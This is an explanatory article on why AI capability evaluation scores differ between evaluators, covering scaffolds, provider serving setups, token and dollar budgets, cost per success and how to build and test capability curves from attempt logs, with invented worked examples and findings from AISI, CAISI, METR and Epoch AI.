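# Reproducing AI capability evaluations when inference budgets and serving setups differ

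## What a capability score depends on

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as answering chemistry questions, repairing faulty programs or breaking into computer systems, and reports the share the model solves. The tasks and the rule for scoring them make up a benchmark. Most capability evaluations test language models, which read and write text in units called tokens, often a word or part of a word. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes computation. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, and evaluators usually measure it in tokens or dollars.

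A capability score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Those conditions include the software that put the questions to the model, the amount of computation the evaluator allowed, and the servers that ran the model. Two careful evaluators can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

### Who tests from outside, and what rests on the result

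Developers test their own models and publish the scores. Governments and independent researchers also test them, because a company has an interest in how its product scores.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that dates from 2023. Its tests, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them, cover chemistry and biology as well as the skills a system would need to operate without human direction; it also maintains a large suite of hacking tasks. Its American counterpart sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Until 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements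 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its position has since become less certain. In November the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It still issues guidance: later that month it requested public comment on a draft document, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.)

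Two private organisations matter as much for the methods. METR, a research nonprofit, is best known for estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. Epoch AI, which is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, collects benchmark results from other sources and adds its own. It publishes the logs for most of its own runs, so anyone can read what the model wrote and how the software graded it.

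Governments use the results in decisions about models nearing public release. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* notes that the US centre has a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before deployment. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the responsible minister described the purpose of testing as finding and fixing vulnerabilities before a system is in wide use. Errors in the score carry over into such decisions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that testing a model with too small a compute budget can make it look weaker than it would be in realistic use, and so mislead people judging deployment, economic value or risk.

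### One task from prompt to score

A post in Epoch AI's newsletter divides the influences on a score into benchmark setup (how the evaluator runs the test) and model access (how the evaluator reaches the model). Evaluators control most of the setup, but other companies control much of the access.

In one example task, the model has to repair a small calendar program that gives the wrong weekday for dates before 1970. The work starts in the scaffold (some papers call it the harness), the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and runs its actions. The scaffold fits the task description into a prompt template, may add a system message with standing instructions, and lists the tools, here a command line and a file editor. The evaluator chooses all of this. Prompt wording varies even for simple multiple-choice tests, because each of the common software packages has its own template.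 In its post, Epoch AI treats the scaffold as the most influential part of the setup for tasks that take many steps with tools.

The scaffold also enforces the stopping rules. An attempt, also called a trajectory or sample, is one independent run of a model on one task, from first prompt to stop. The token budget is the most tokens an attempt may use. Evaluators cap tokens, steps, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable, as AISI explains, though scores often rise when the cap does. Other rules apply within the budget. In the experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the scaffold replaced earlier parts of an attempt with a summary (context compaction) once the running text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could also revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. An evaluation that accepts only one submission is a different test, even with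 the same tasks and budget.

The scaffold sends settings for the model's output with each request, including temperature and reasoning effort. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At every step the model gives each possible next token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the token with the highest score. Reasoning effort controls how long the model reasons before it answers. The evaluator picks the level, but the provider decides which levels exist and what "high" means. Some providers do not let customers set the temperature.

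Model access begins when the request leaves the evaluator's computer through an API (application programming interface), the format and address one program uses to send requests to another. A company may offer two APIs to the same model, with some features in only one. An evaluator may also use an aggregator, a service that passes requests to many providers through one common interface and can introduce its own faults. The provider is the company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. It may be the developer or, if anyone can download the model's weights, one of many competing hosts.

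On the provider's servers, software wraps the messages in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the instructions from the user's text and the model's replies. It then converts the result into tokens, groups it with other customers' requests into a batch and runs the batch through the model. The evaluator normally sees only the text that comes back. The serving configuration is everything the provider sets in this process: hardware, software, numerical precision, batching, template, limits and defaults. Many hosts use quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Some cut answers off at a shorter length than the customer asked for. For such reasons, the same model can score differently with different providers. Even one provider may answer identical requests differently because rounding in the arithmetic varies.

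The developer controls the model, above all the checkpoint, which is one fixed version of its weights. It also decides which safeguards apply during the evaluation. These can make the model refuse a task, which a capability test counts as a failure. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model with downloadable weights, the US centre CAISI ran three American models for comparison with their system-level safeguards off, although the publicly available versions have them on. This requires the developer's consent. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or forgo their evaluations altogether.

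The scaffold runs the command in the model's reply, perhaps opening the calendar program's source file, and sends the result back in a new request. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The commands run in an execution environment, typically an isolated virtual computer that the evaluator maintains, and a missing software package there can make a task impossible. At the end, a verifier checks the work. For the calendar program, the verifier is a set of hidden tests; for an exam question, it may be a few lines of code that look for a letter, or a second model that grades the answer. A strict verifier can fail correct work. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and some older models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A verifier that checks only the outcome can also pass bad work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told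 the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

When a model's weights are downloadable, evaluators can host it themselves and control most aspects of model access. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. It used the quantized 8-bit version because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to customers. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, context length and system prompt, and set reasoning to the maximum. For most tasks that required tools, it used a standard scaffold with a budget of 500,000 or 1 million "weighted tokens", depending on the benchmark. This measure counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%, so it is not comparable with a plain token count. CAISI had to use commercial APIs for the American models, so it could document its requests but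 not the serving configuration.

### One model, two scores

In an invented example of how these settings combine, two teams test the same checkpoint on the same 200 programming tasks, with one attempt per task.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | command line | command line, file editor, context compaction |
| Token budget per attempt | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Reasoning effort | medium | high |
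| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Provider | the developer | another host |
| Longest single reply the server allows | 64,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Tasks solved | 100 (50%) | 130 (65%) |

Both teams solved 88 of the tasks. Team B alone solved another 42, and in 36 of those the logs show that team A's attempt hit its token budget while the model was still working. Team A alone solved 12, and in 8 of those team B's host had cut the model off mid-reply. The logs show no fault in the other 10 tasks, 6 solved only by team B and 4 only by team A, and these differences may be due to random sampling at temperature 1.

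So the 15-point gap is a net figure, and team B's score is too low as well. With a host that allowed longer replies, it might have reached 138 tasks, or 69%. These two runs also can't show how much of team B's lead came from the budget, because team B raised the reasoning effort and used a better scaffold too. Separating the three effects would take further runs that change one setting at a time.

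### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A person who asks whether team B's 65% is reproducible could have any of three things in mind.

The strictest standard of reproduction is identical output, where the same request returns the same text, token for token. This helps engineers find bugs. It is hard to achieve on someone else's servers, and it is not very relevant to testing a capability claim, since a perfect replay of team B's run would also repeat the 8 replies that the host cut short.

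A looser demand is that a second run under the same conditions differ from the first by no more than sampling error, the variation expected from chance. The simplest estimate of the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. For a score of 130 out of 200, or 65%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a repeat at 63% would be within sampling error. For this reason, Epoch AI runs most models several times on each of its own benchmarks and reports a standard error. Its average for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of graduate-level science questions was still well below the figure claimed by the developer, Anthropic. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which, because testers often don't report the prompt and the temperature.

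In the third meaning, another evaluator independently reaches the same conclusion using its own scaffold, its own way of accessing the model and perhaps its own tasks. Both evaluators might conclude, for example, that the model can repair most ordinary bugs unaided, or that it is weaker than a named rival, even if their scores differ.

An outside audit needs this third kind because the decision that follows depends on the judgement and seldom on the exact percentage. Agreement between scores is still useful as a check on the test setup. Before relying on its own installation of GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced the developer's published results on one science and one mathematics benchmark to rule out configuration errors and serious performance loss from quantization.

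The same assessment also shows why matching scores are not enough. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, when they used a similar number of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model for coding. But it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks, since Z.ai's claim was about standard coding benchmarks and CAISI had built a new one that no model could have seen in training. The new test is more informative for a government that wants to know how good the model is at unfamiliar work.

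Reaching "the same conclusion" is a softer standard than matching a number, and two evaluators with quite different scores could each claim to have confirmed the other. Evaluators can address this by writing down beforehand what result would count against the claim. Evaluations may also be only partly independent. Epoch AI and CAISI both run evaluations on Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, so a fault in Inspect could produce the same wrong answer in both places.

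## Choosing an inference budget

In the invented example above, team A ran out of tokens on most of the tasks that only team B solved. Anyone who repeats such a test first has to choose a unit for the budget and then an amount. Choosing the unit takes some care, because the same attempt can look large in one unit and small in another.

### What each unit leaves uncontrolled

AISI sets its budgets in total tokens, which count everything the model reads and writes. A language model retains nothing between requests, so at every turn (one reply from the model plus the result of any tool it used) the scaffold sends the whole history again, and all of it counts toward the budget again. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens in each turn and a tool returns another 1,000. After 100 turns, the model has written 100,000 tokens but read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 9.9 million. This uses up a budget of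 10 million total tokens, and 99% of it is input that consists almost entirely of repeated history.

Most providers charge less for repeated input because they cache the processed text instead of computing it again. At hypothetical prices of $10 per million output tokens, $2 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, the 100-turn attempt costs $3.34 if the cache works at every turn and $20.80 if it never does, even though the model does the same work and uses the same number of tokens. One way to avoid this discrepancy is to use CAISI's weighted tokens, which count repeated input at a small fraction of output. The same attempt would use roughly 340,000 weighted tokens, so CAISI's budget of 500,000 allows more work than 500,000 tokens counted equally. The scaffold also matters, because one that compacts the history early resends less text and fits more turns into the same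 token total.

An output-token budget avoids the repetition. For a set of unsolved mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a budget of one million output tokens per attempt, with compaction as necessary and four attempts per problem. This kind of budget does not count what a model reads, so it leaves out the extra computation used by a model that opens long files or many search results instead of working from memory. The same number of tokens can also represent different amounts of text for different models, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways.

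Turns are easier to count than tokens. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the security company Irregular gave each attempt 1,000 turns, while AISI gave its own attempts 50 million total tokens. But a turn may hold anything from a one-line command to a long chain of reasoning, and later turns use more tokens because the model re-reads a longer history. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, allow 50 to 250 turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* converts these limits to about 473,000 and 16 million total tokens, so five times the turns came to 34 times the tokens. Re-reading alone would account for a factor of about 25 if every turn added the same amount of text.

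How much a model can do within a wall-clock time limit depends on the servers. An evaluator who reruns a test with a faster provider gives the model a larger budget without changing any setting, and a slow compilation or download uses up time in which the model produces nothing. TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. Under the shortest limits, a busy server could determine the result. Evaluators can guard against stalls with a separate limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, put a 90-minute limit on each reply and reran every attempt that hit it.

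A dollar budget weights output, new input and cached input tokens by their listed prices, which allows comparisons between models that use tokens differently. However, if a provider halves its prices, a rerun at the same dollar limit gives the model twice as many tokens. Dollar figures also tend to cover only the cost of running the model. METR argues that spending should ideally include every cost, such as the cost of running experiments when the task is to speed up a program.

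The reasoning effort setting changes how fast a model uses its budget but doesn't impose a fixed limit. The same AISI researchers chose "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. They also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call (a single request to the model) because accuracy on one of their benchmarks reportedly peaked there. Separately, they limited each whole attempt to between 5 million and 30 million total tokens on the five main benchmarks. On a task with hundreds of turns, the model can reason up to the per-call limit repeatedly. On an exam question that it answers in one call, it can use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, and the total limit has no effect unless the model may try again. A report that gives only one of the two limits can therefore mislead by a factor of several hundred.

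### Fixing the spending or fixing the score

The amount depends on what the evaluator wants to report. In a taxonomy of capability metrics from July 2026, METR starts from a function *s<sub>A</sub>*(*x*), the score that an AI agent reaches with expenditure *x*, where *x* may be money, tokens or time. Three of its metrics need nothing but this function:

- **Score at fixed expenditure.** The evaluator picks an amount *x̄* and reports *s<sub>A</sub>*(*x̄*). Most evaluations work this way.
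- **Score at practical plateau.** The evaluator reports the score at the point where the slope of *s<sub>A</sub>* falls below some chosen value.
- **Expenditure at fixed score.** The evaluator picks a target score *s̄* and reports the smallest expenditure that reaches it, *s<sub>A</sub>*<sup>−1</sup>(*s̄*).

A hypothetical model solves 40% of a benchmark at $1 per task, 55% at $10, 60% at $100 and 61% at $1,000. With a fixed budget of $10 per task, its score is 55%. If "plateau" means a gain of less than 2 points from a tenfold increase in spending, the plateau begins at $100 and the score is 60%. With a threshold of 6 points, it begins at $10 and the score is 55% again. A score of 50% requires between $1 and $10 per task, and the budget needed for 70% is unknown, if one exists.

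Each metric has different limitations. METR argues that a score at fixed expenditure is enough when the curve flattens early, but becomes less useful when scores are still rising at high expenditure. The plateau score has no definite value if the curve never flattens. Expenditure at fixed score is useful for measuring how quickly a known ability gets cheaper, but it yields no number for a model that cannot reach the target score.

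For curves that keep rising, METR's alternative is to report the returns, such as the points gained from each tenfold increase in spending. Other metrics in the taxonomy compare the agent with people. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. It has no finite value if the agent beats people at every budget. METR's better-known time horizon also needs a spending cap, because the agent's attempts run at some fixed expenditure.

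METR notes that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that a model's approach may also depend on the budget it expects. Ideally, the evaluator tells the model its budget and the scoring rule, although METR does not know how large the effect is. Anyone repeating the evaluation should at least tell the model whatever the first evaluator told it.

### Low caps, plateaus and dollar limits

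AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the clearest example of a deliberately low cap. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating time horizons on a suite of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI acknowledges that this understates what current models can do, but it wants results that are comparable over several years of models. It also needs the cap to calculate time horizons at 80% reliability, because success rates are too high without it.

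The cap barely keeps the task suite difficult enough to measure recent models. Six tasks take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Under the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the cap. The upper error bars for both models are therefore very wide. The tight budget is a substitute for harder tasks, some of which AISI is now building. Applying the same low cap to every model also biases comparisons over time. It measures what models can do with a small budget, and it understates the newest models most because they gain disproportionately from higher limits.

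The opposite policy is to set the cap high enough that it no longer affects scores. METR quotes its 2025 paper on time horizons, which reports token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. If both caps are that high, two evaluators should get about the same score even when their caps differ, which makes results much easier to reproduce. But it is hard to know whether a cap is high enough. AISI went up to 50 million tokens on its self-contained hacking tasks and later found higher scores for the latest models at more than 100 million. On its cyber ranges, which simulate an attack on a whole company network, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

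Predictions of where a curve will flatten have a poor record. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that the evaluators working on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, were confident that the models of the time would level off as inference compute grew. Extending the straight line turned out to be the better guess. A plateau found for one model also may not hold for its successor. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the largest token budget that models can use productively grows over time. An evaluator who caps the budget at the plateau therefore has to find it again for each generation of models, and has to pay for runs beyond it to confirm that it is there.

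Sometimes nobody can afford to run an evaluation until scores plateau. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, says in his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026) that safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. On those figures, the budget that matters for a safety decision is 100,000 times the test budget, and scores could plateau anywhere between the two or beyond. Brown adds that if a model can work for a month, the only sure way to learn what it can do in that time is to run it for a month. He recommends plotting scores against compute or time. In the abstract of his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and trends relevant to safety.

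Despite this objection, evaluators can defend using a fixed cap to compare models, as long as they state it. Two models that had the same 2.5 million tokens under the same rules can be compared, wherever their scores plateau, and another evaluator can repeat the comparison next year. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends matched budgets for tracking progress, though over a large shared range rather than at a single low point. A capped score cannot establish what a model is unable to do. If the score is still rising at the cap, it is a lower bound, and Brown's objection still fully applies when a government wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

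Epoch AI set the budget in dollars for a benchmark on which nearly every attempt fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, which Bloom selected from 652 for interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, 2026). A run that spent the full budget on every problem would cost $20,400. The two limits affect models differently. A cheap model may well reach the time limit first, because at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens it would have to process almost 1,200 tokens a second to spend $300 in 72 hours.

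Within that budget, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved. That list covers every solution, with or without AI, and Epoch AI marks its official benchmark runs separately from its other attempts, so the difference between 2 and 17 should not be read as the effect of a bigger budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the most impressive AI results on Erdős problems have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments that produced them. Those unpublished efforts may deserve a higher score than the $300 run, but an outsider can repeat only the $300 run, because Epoch AI has published the code and the list of problems.

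### Lowest cost per success

Irregular proposed using the data to set the cap at the budget where cost per success is lowest. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal error or faces a problem it can't solve.

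In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a set of hard tasks. Each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens, at an average price of $0.20 per million, and stops early if the model solves the task. Four attempts succeed within the first 2 million tokens, using 1 million on average. Another 21 succeed between 2 million and 10 million, using 5 million on average, and another 8 between 10 million and 50 million, using 25 million on average. The evaluator can use the logs to work out what the results would have been with a lower cap.

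| Budget per attempt | Successes | Total tokens used | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4 | 196 million | $39.20 | $9.80 |
| 10 million | 25 | 859 million | $171.80 | $6.87 |
| 50 million | 33 | 3,659 million | $731.80 | $22.18 |

In the middle row, for instance, the successes used 4 × 1 + 21 × 5 = 109 million tokens and the 75 failures used 10 million each. Of the three budgets, 10 million has the lowest cost per success. Raising the cap from 2 million to 10 million added 21 successes for $132.60, or $6.31 each, which is below the earlier average of $9.80, so the average fell. Raising it to 50 million added 8 more for another $560, or $70 each, so the average rose.

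In the example, an evaluator who follows the rule stops at 10 million tokens and reports a success rate of 25%, although the model can reach 33%. The missing 8 points may not matter to a company deciding whether to automate a routine job, since each costs ten times the average. But an attacker who wants to get into one particular system might willingly pay $70. Cost per success measures economic feasibility, so an evaluator who needs to estimate the most a model can do should not use it to set the cap.

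AISI and Irregular each plotted cost per success against inference budget for a subset of difficult real tasks. In both sets, cost per success fell and then rose, as expected, so the minimum lay below the largest budgets tested, which were 50 million tokens for AISI and 1,000 turns for Irregular. Where the minimum lies depends on the model and tasks, and AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators plot the curve for their own.

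Individual runs were cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid around $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost for a 1,000-turn run was under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few approached $100. The expense comes from the number of runs. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model.

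METR cites a 2025 paper that defines a model's cost-of-pass on a task as *C*/*R*, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If attempts are independent, a user needs 1/*R* of them on average to get one success, so *C*/*R* is the expected price of a correct answer. This is close to cost per success for a single task, but the two measures can differ over a whole benchmark. A task that the model never solves has an infinite cost-of-pass, but it adds only the price of its failed attempts to a pooled cost per success. Two evaluators comparing costs should check that they pooled in the same way.

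### What published evaluations disclose

These rules help a second evaluator only if the first one published its limits. An appendix to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists what earlier sources disclosed about their test setups on the study's seven benchmarks. The sources are mainly papers that introduced a benchmark, developers' model documentation and launch posts, and leaderboards. Of the 61 entries, 42 (69%) give no token budget and 57 (93%) give no cap on turns. Time limits are missing from 47 entries, cost caps from 57, the number of attempts per task from 34, and the number of answers a model could submit from 28.

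The caption gives the number of sources as 61 in one sentence and 60 in another. The percentages use 61 as the denominator, and dividing by 60 would change each by less than two percentage points. Each entry pairs a benchmark with a source, so an announcement that reports scores on two benchmarks appears twice.

Well over half of the entries give no limit in tokens, turns, time or dollars. This figure is more telling than the 93% for turn caps, because an evaluator who limits tokens has little need to limit turns as well. The record is weakest for SWE-Bench Pro, where almost all entries are companies' announcements of their own products. Apart from the benchmark's own paper and one leaderboard, only one source mentions any such limit. Readers of the other sources cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or a cap.

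The researchers converted the publicly available limits to total tokens per attempt. The last column gives the caps they used themselves or, for the two hacking benchmarks, the caps in the AISI data they reused.

| Benchmark | Published limit | Approximate total tokens | Cap in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million |
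| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 50 to 250 turns | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million total tokens | 1 million | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 16,000 to 64,000 output tokens | 64,000 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 output tokens | 16,000 | 10 million |
| AISI's self-contained hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | same | 50 million |
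| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 10 million to 100 million tokens | same | 100 million |

The first two rows are estimates. The researchers used their own logs to look up how many tokens each model had used by the time the published limit would have stopped it, so a faster server or a wordier model would produce different numbers. For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, they treated a limit on output tokens as a limit on total tokens, which makes little difference when a model reads one question and answers it once. Published limits also change. Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath budget from 100,000 tokens to 1 million, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

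AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that some organisations now do so, but not consistently. AISI includes the budget when it states a time horizon. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in its suite.

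## Measuring performance as the budget grows

AISI's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies to only one budget, 2.5 million tokens. With more tokens the model might do much better or no better, and a single figure cannot show which. An evaluator can find out by measuring the capability curve, the score as a function of the inference compute allowed. This usually takes only one set of runs with a high cap, because the evaluator can use the logs of a long attempt to see how far the model had got at every smaller budget.

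### From logs to a curve

The method needs two numbers from each attempt: the score the model finally earned, and the total tokens it had used when it first earned that score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* calls them *s<sub>i</sub>* and *κ<sub>i</sub>* for attempt *i*. On a pass-or-fail task, *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if any answer the model submitted was correct and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then has a curve with a single step:

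*S<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = *s<sub>i</sub>* if *κ<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The capability curve is the average of these steps over all *N* attempts:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *S<sub>i</sub>*(*t*).

Suppose a model makes ten attempts, each capped at 10 million tokens. Four fail, and the other six first succeed after 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 3, 6 and 9 million tokens. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. Evaluators normally plot score against budget with a logarithmic token axis, on which every tenfold increase has the same width.

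A curve built this way can never fall, because the formula counts the best answer so far, even if the model later submits a worse one. A real user has to settle for one answer. The researchers also rescored the attempts in which models got no feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and the drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

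The logs must contain a running token count and the verifier's result for every submission. This is easy when the verifier is a quick unit test, but METR notes that it becomes difficult when checking an intermediate result takes a lot of resources.

### Testing whether the curve has flattened

The height of the curve at the cap does not show whether the model had stopped improving. For that, the same study measures the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

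*g*<sub>cap</sub> = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub>(2),

where *y* is the score in percentage points. A doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing by log<sub>10</sub>(2) converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat anything below 1 point as "weak remaining growth", in effect a plateau. They present this threshold as a descriptive convention and do not derive it from anything.

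In the following invented example, two models each make 1,000 attempts with a cap of 10 million tokens.

| Budget | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 52.0% | 42.2% |
| 2.5 million | 57.0% | 48.0% |
| 5 million | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| 10 million | 59.6% | 59.6% |

Both models score 59.6% at the cap. Model P gained 0.2 points in the last doubling, a slope of 0.2/0.301 = 0.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so it has reached a plateau. Model Q gained 5.8 points, a slope of 19.3, and was still improving at the cap. If that slope held, model Q would score about 79% at 100 million tokens, though the data don't guarantee that. An evaluator who had stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have found model P nine points ahead.

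The slope has a sampling error. The difference *y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2) is the share of attempts that first succeeded in the second half of the budget. For model P that is 2 attempts out of 1,000, and the standard error of the slope is about 0.5, so the true slope could well be above 1. Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The threshold is very coarse on small benchmarks. The study had 12 FrontierMath problems with ten attempts at each, or 120 attempts per model. One attempt that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 0.8 points and produces a slope of 2.8, so a model counts as flat only if it has no such attempts.

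A performance curve can also flatten because of the scaffold. Turn caps and timeouts stop attempts before the tokens run out. This study also used a repetition guard, which ended an attempt when a judge model found at least three submissions in a row equivalent. When models got no feedback, the guard ended 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and 100% on HealthBench. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a sizeable share of attempts, about a third, used up the budget. Most of the plateaus therefore come from models that had stopped producing new answers with much of their budget unspent. Evaluators need to log why each attempt ended to interpret a plateau.

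### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tasks were 86 from TerminalBench, 100 each from SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and the 12 FrontierMath problems. Every model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them the scaffold only acknowledged each submission, and in the other five it gave oracle feedback, telling the model whether the answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). All 23,880 attempts used the same scaffold and compaction rule, and all attempts on a given benchmark had the same cap.

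For hacking tasks, the researchers reused AISI data from a very similar setup, with five attempts per task and oracle feedback throughout. Ten models had attempted 71 self-contained tasks, and five models had attempted The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. The two groups overlap with the six main models, and the study includes 12 models in all.

Because the researchers used subsets of the benchmarks and let models resubmit answers, their absolute scores are not comparable with published ones. For each curve, they instead report how much the score rose between a typical published budget and their own cap. Where published limits cover a range, they start from its upper end. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, which assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

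| Benchmark | From published budget to cap | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

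The researchers conclude that both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, the raw gain of 1.3 points is a poor guide to headroom because the budget rose only from 7.3 million to 10 million, less than half a doubling. At the same pace, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, more than on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were also still above the slope test's threshold at the TerminalBench cap, which suggests that more headroom remains. SWE-Bench Pro is close to flat, with some models just above the threshold and others below it.

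In the study, gains varied widely between models, averaging 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The FrontierMath result is based on 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

Scores on the hacking tasks were still rising at much higher token caps. All ten models were above the threshold at 50 million tokens on the self-contained tasks, as were three of the five at 100 million on The Last Ones. The other two had flattened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, appears to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack. Their slopes look alike, so an evaluator has to consider the height of the curve as well as its slope.

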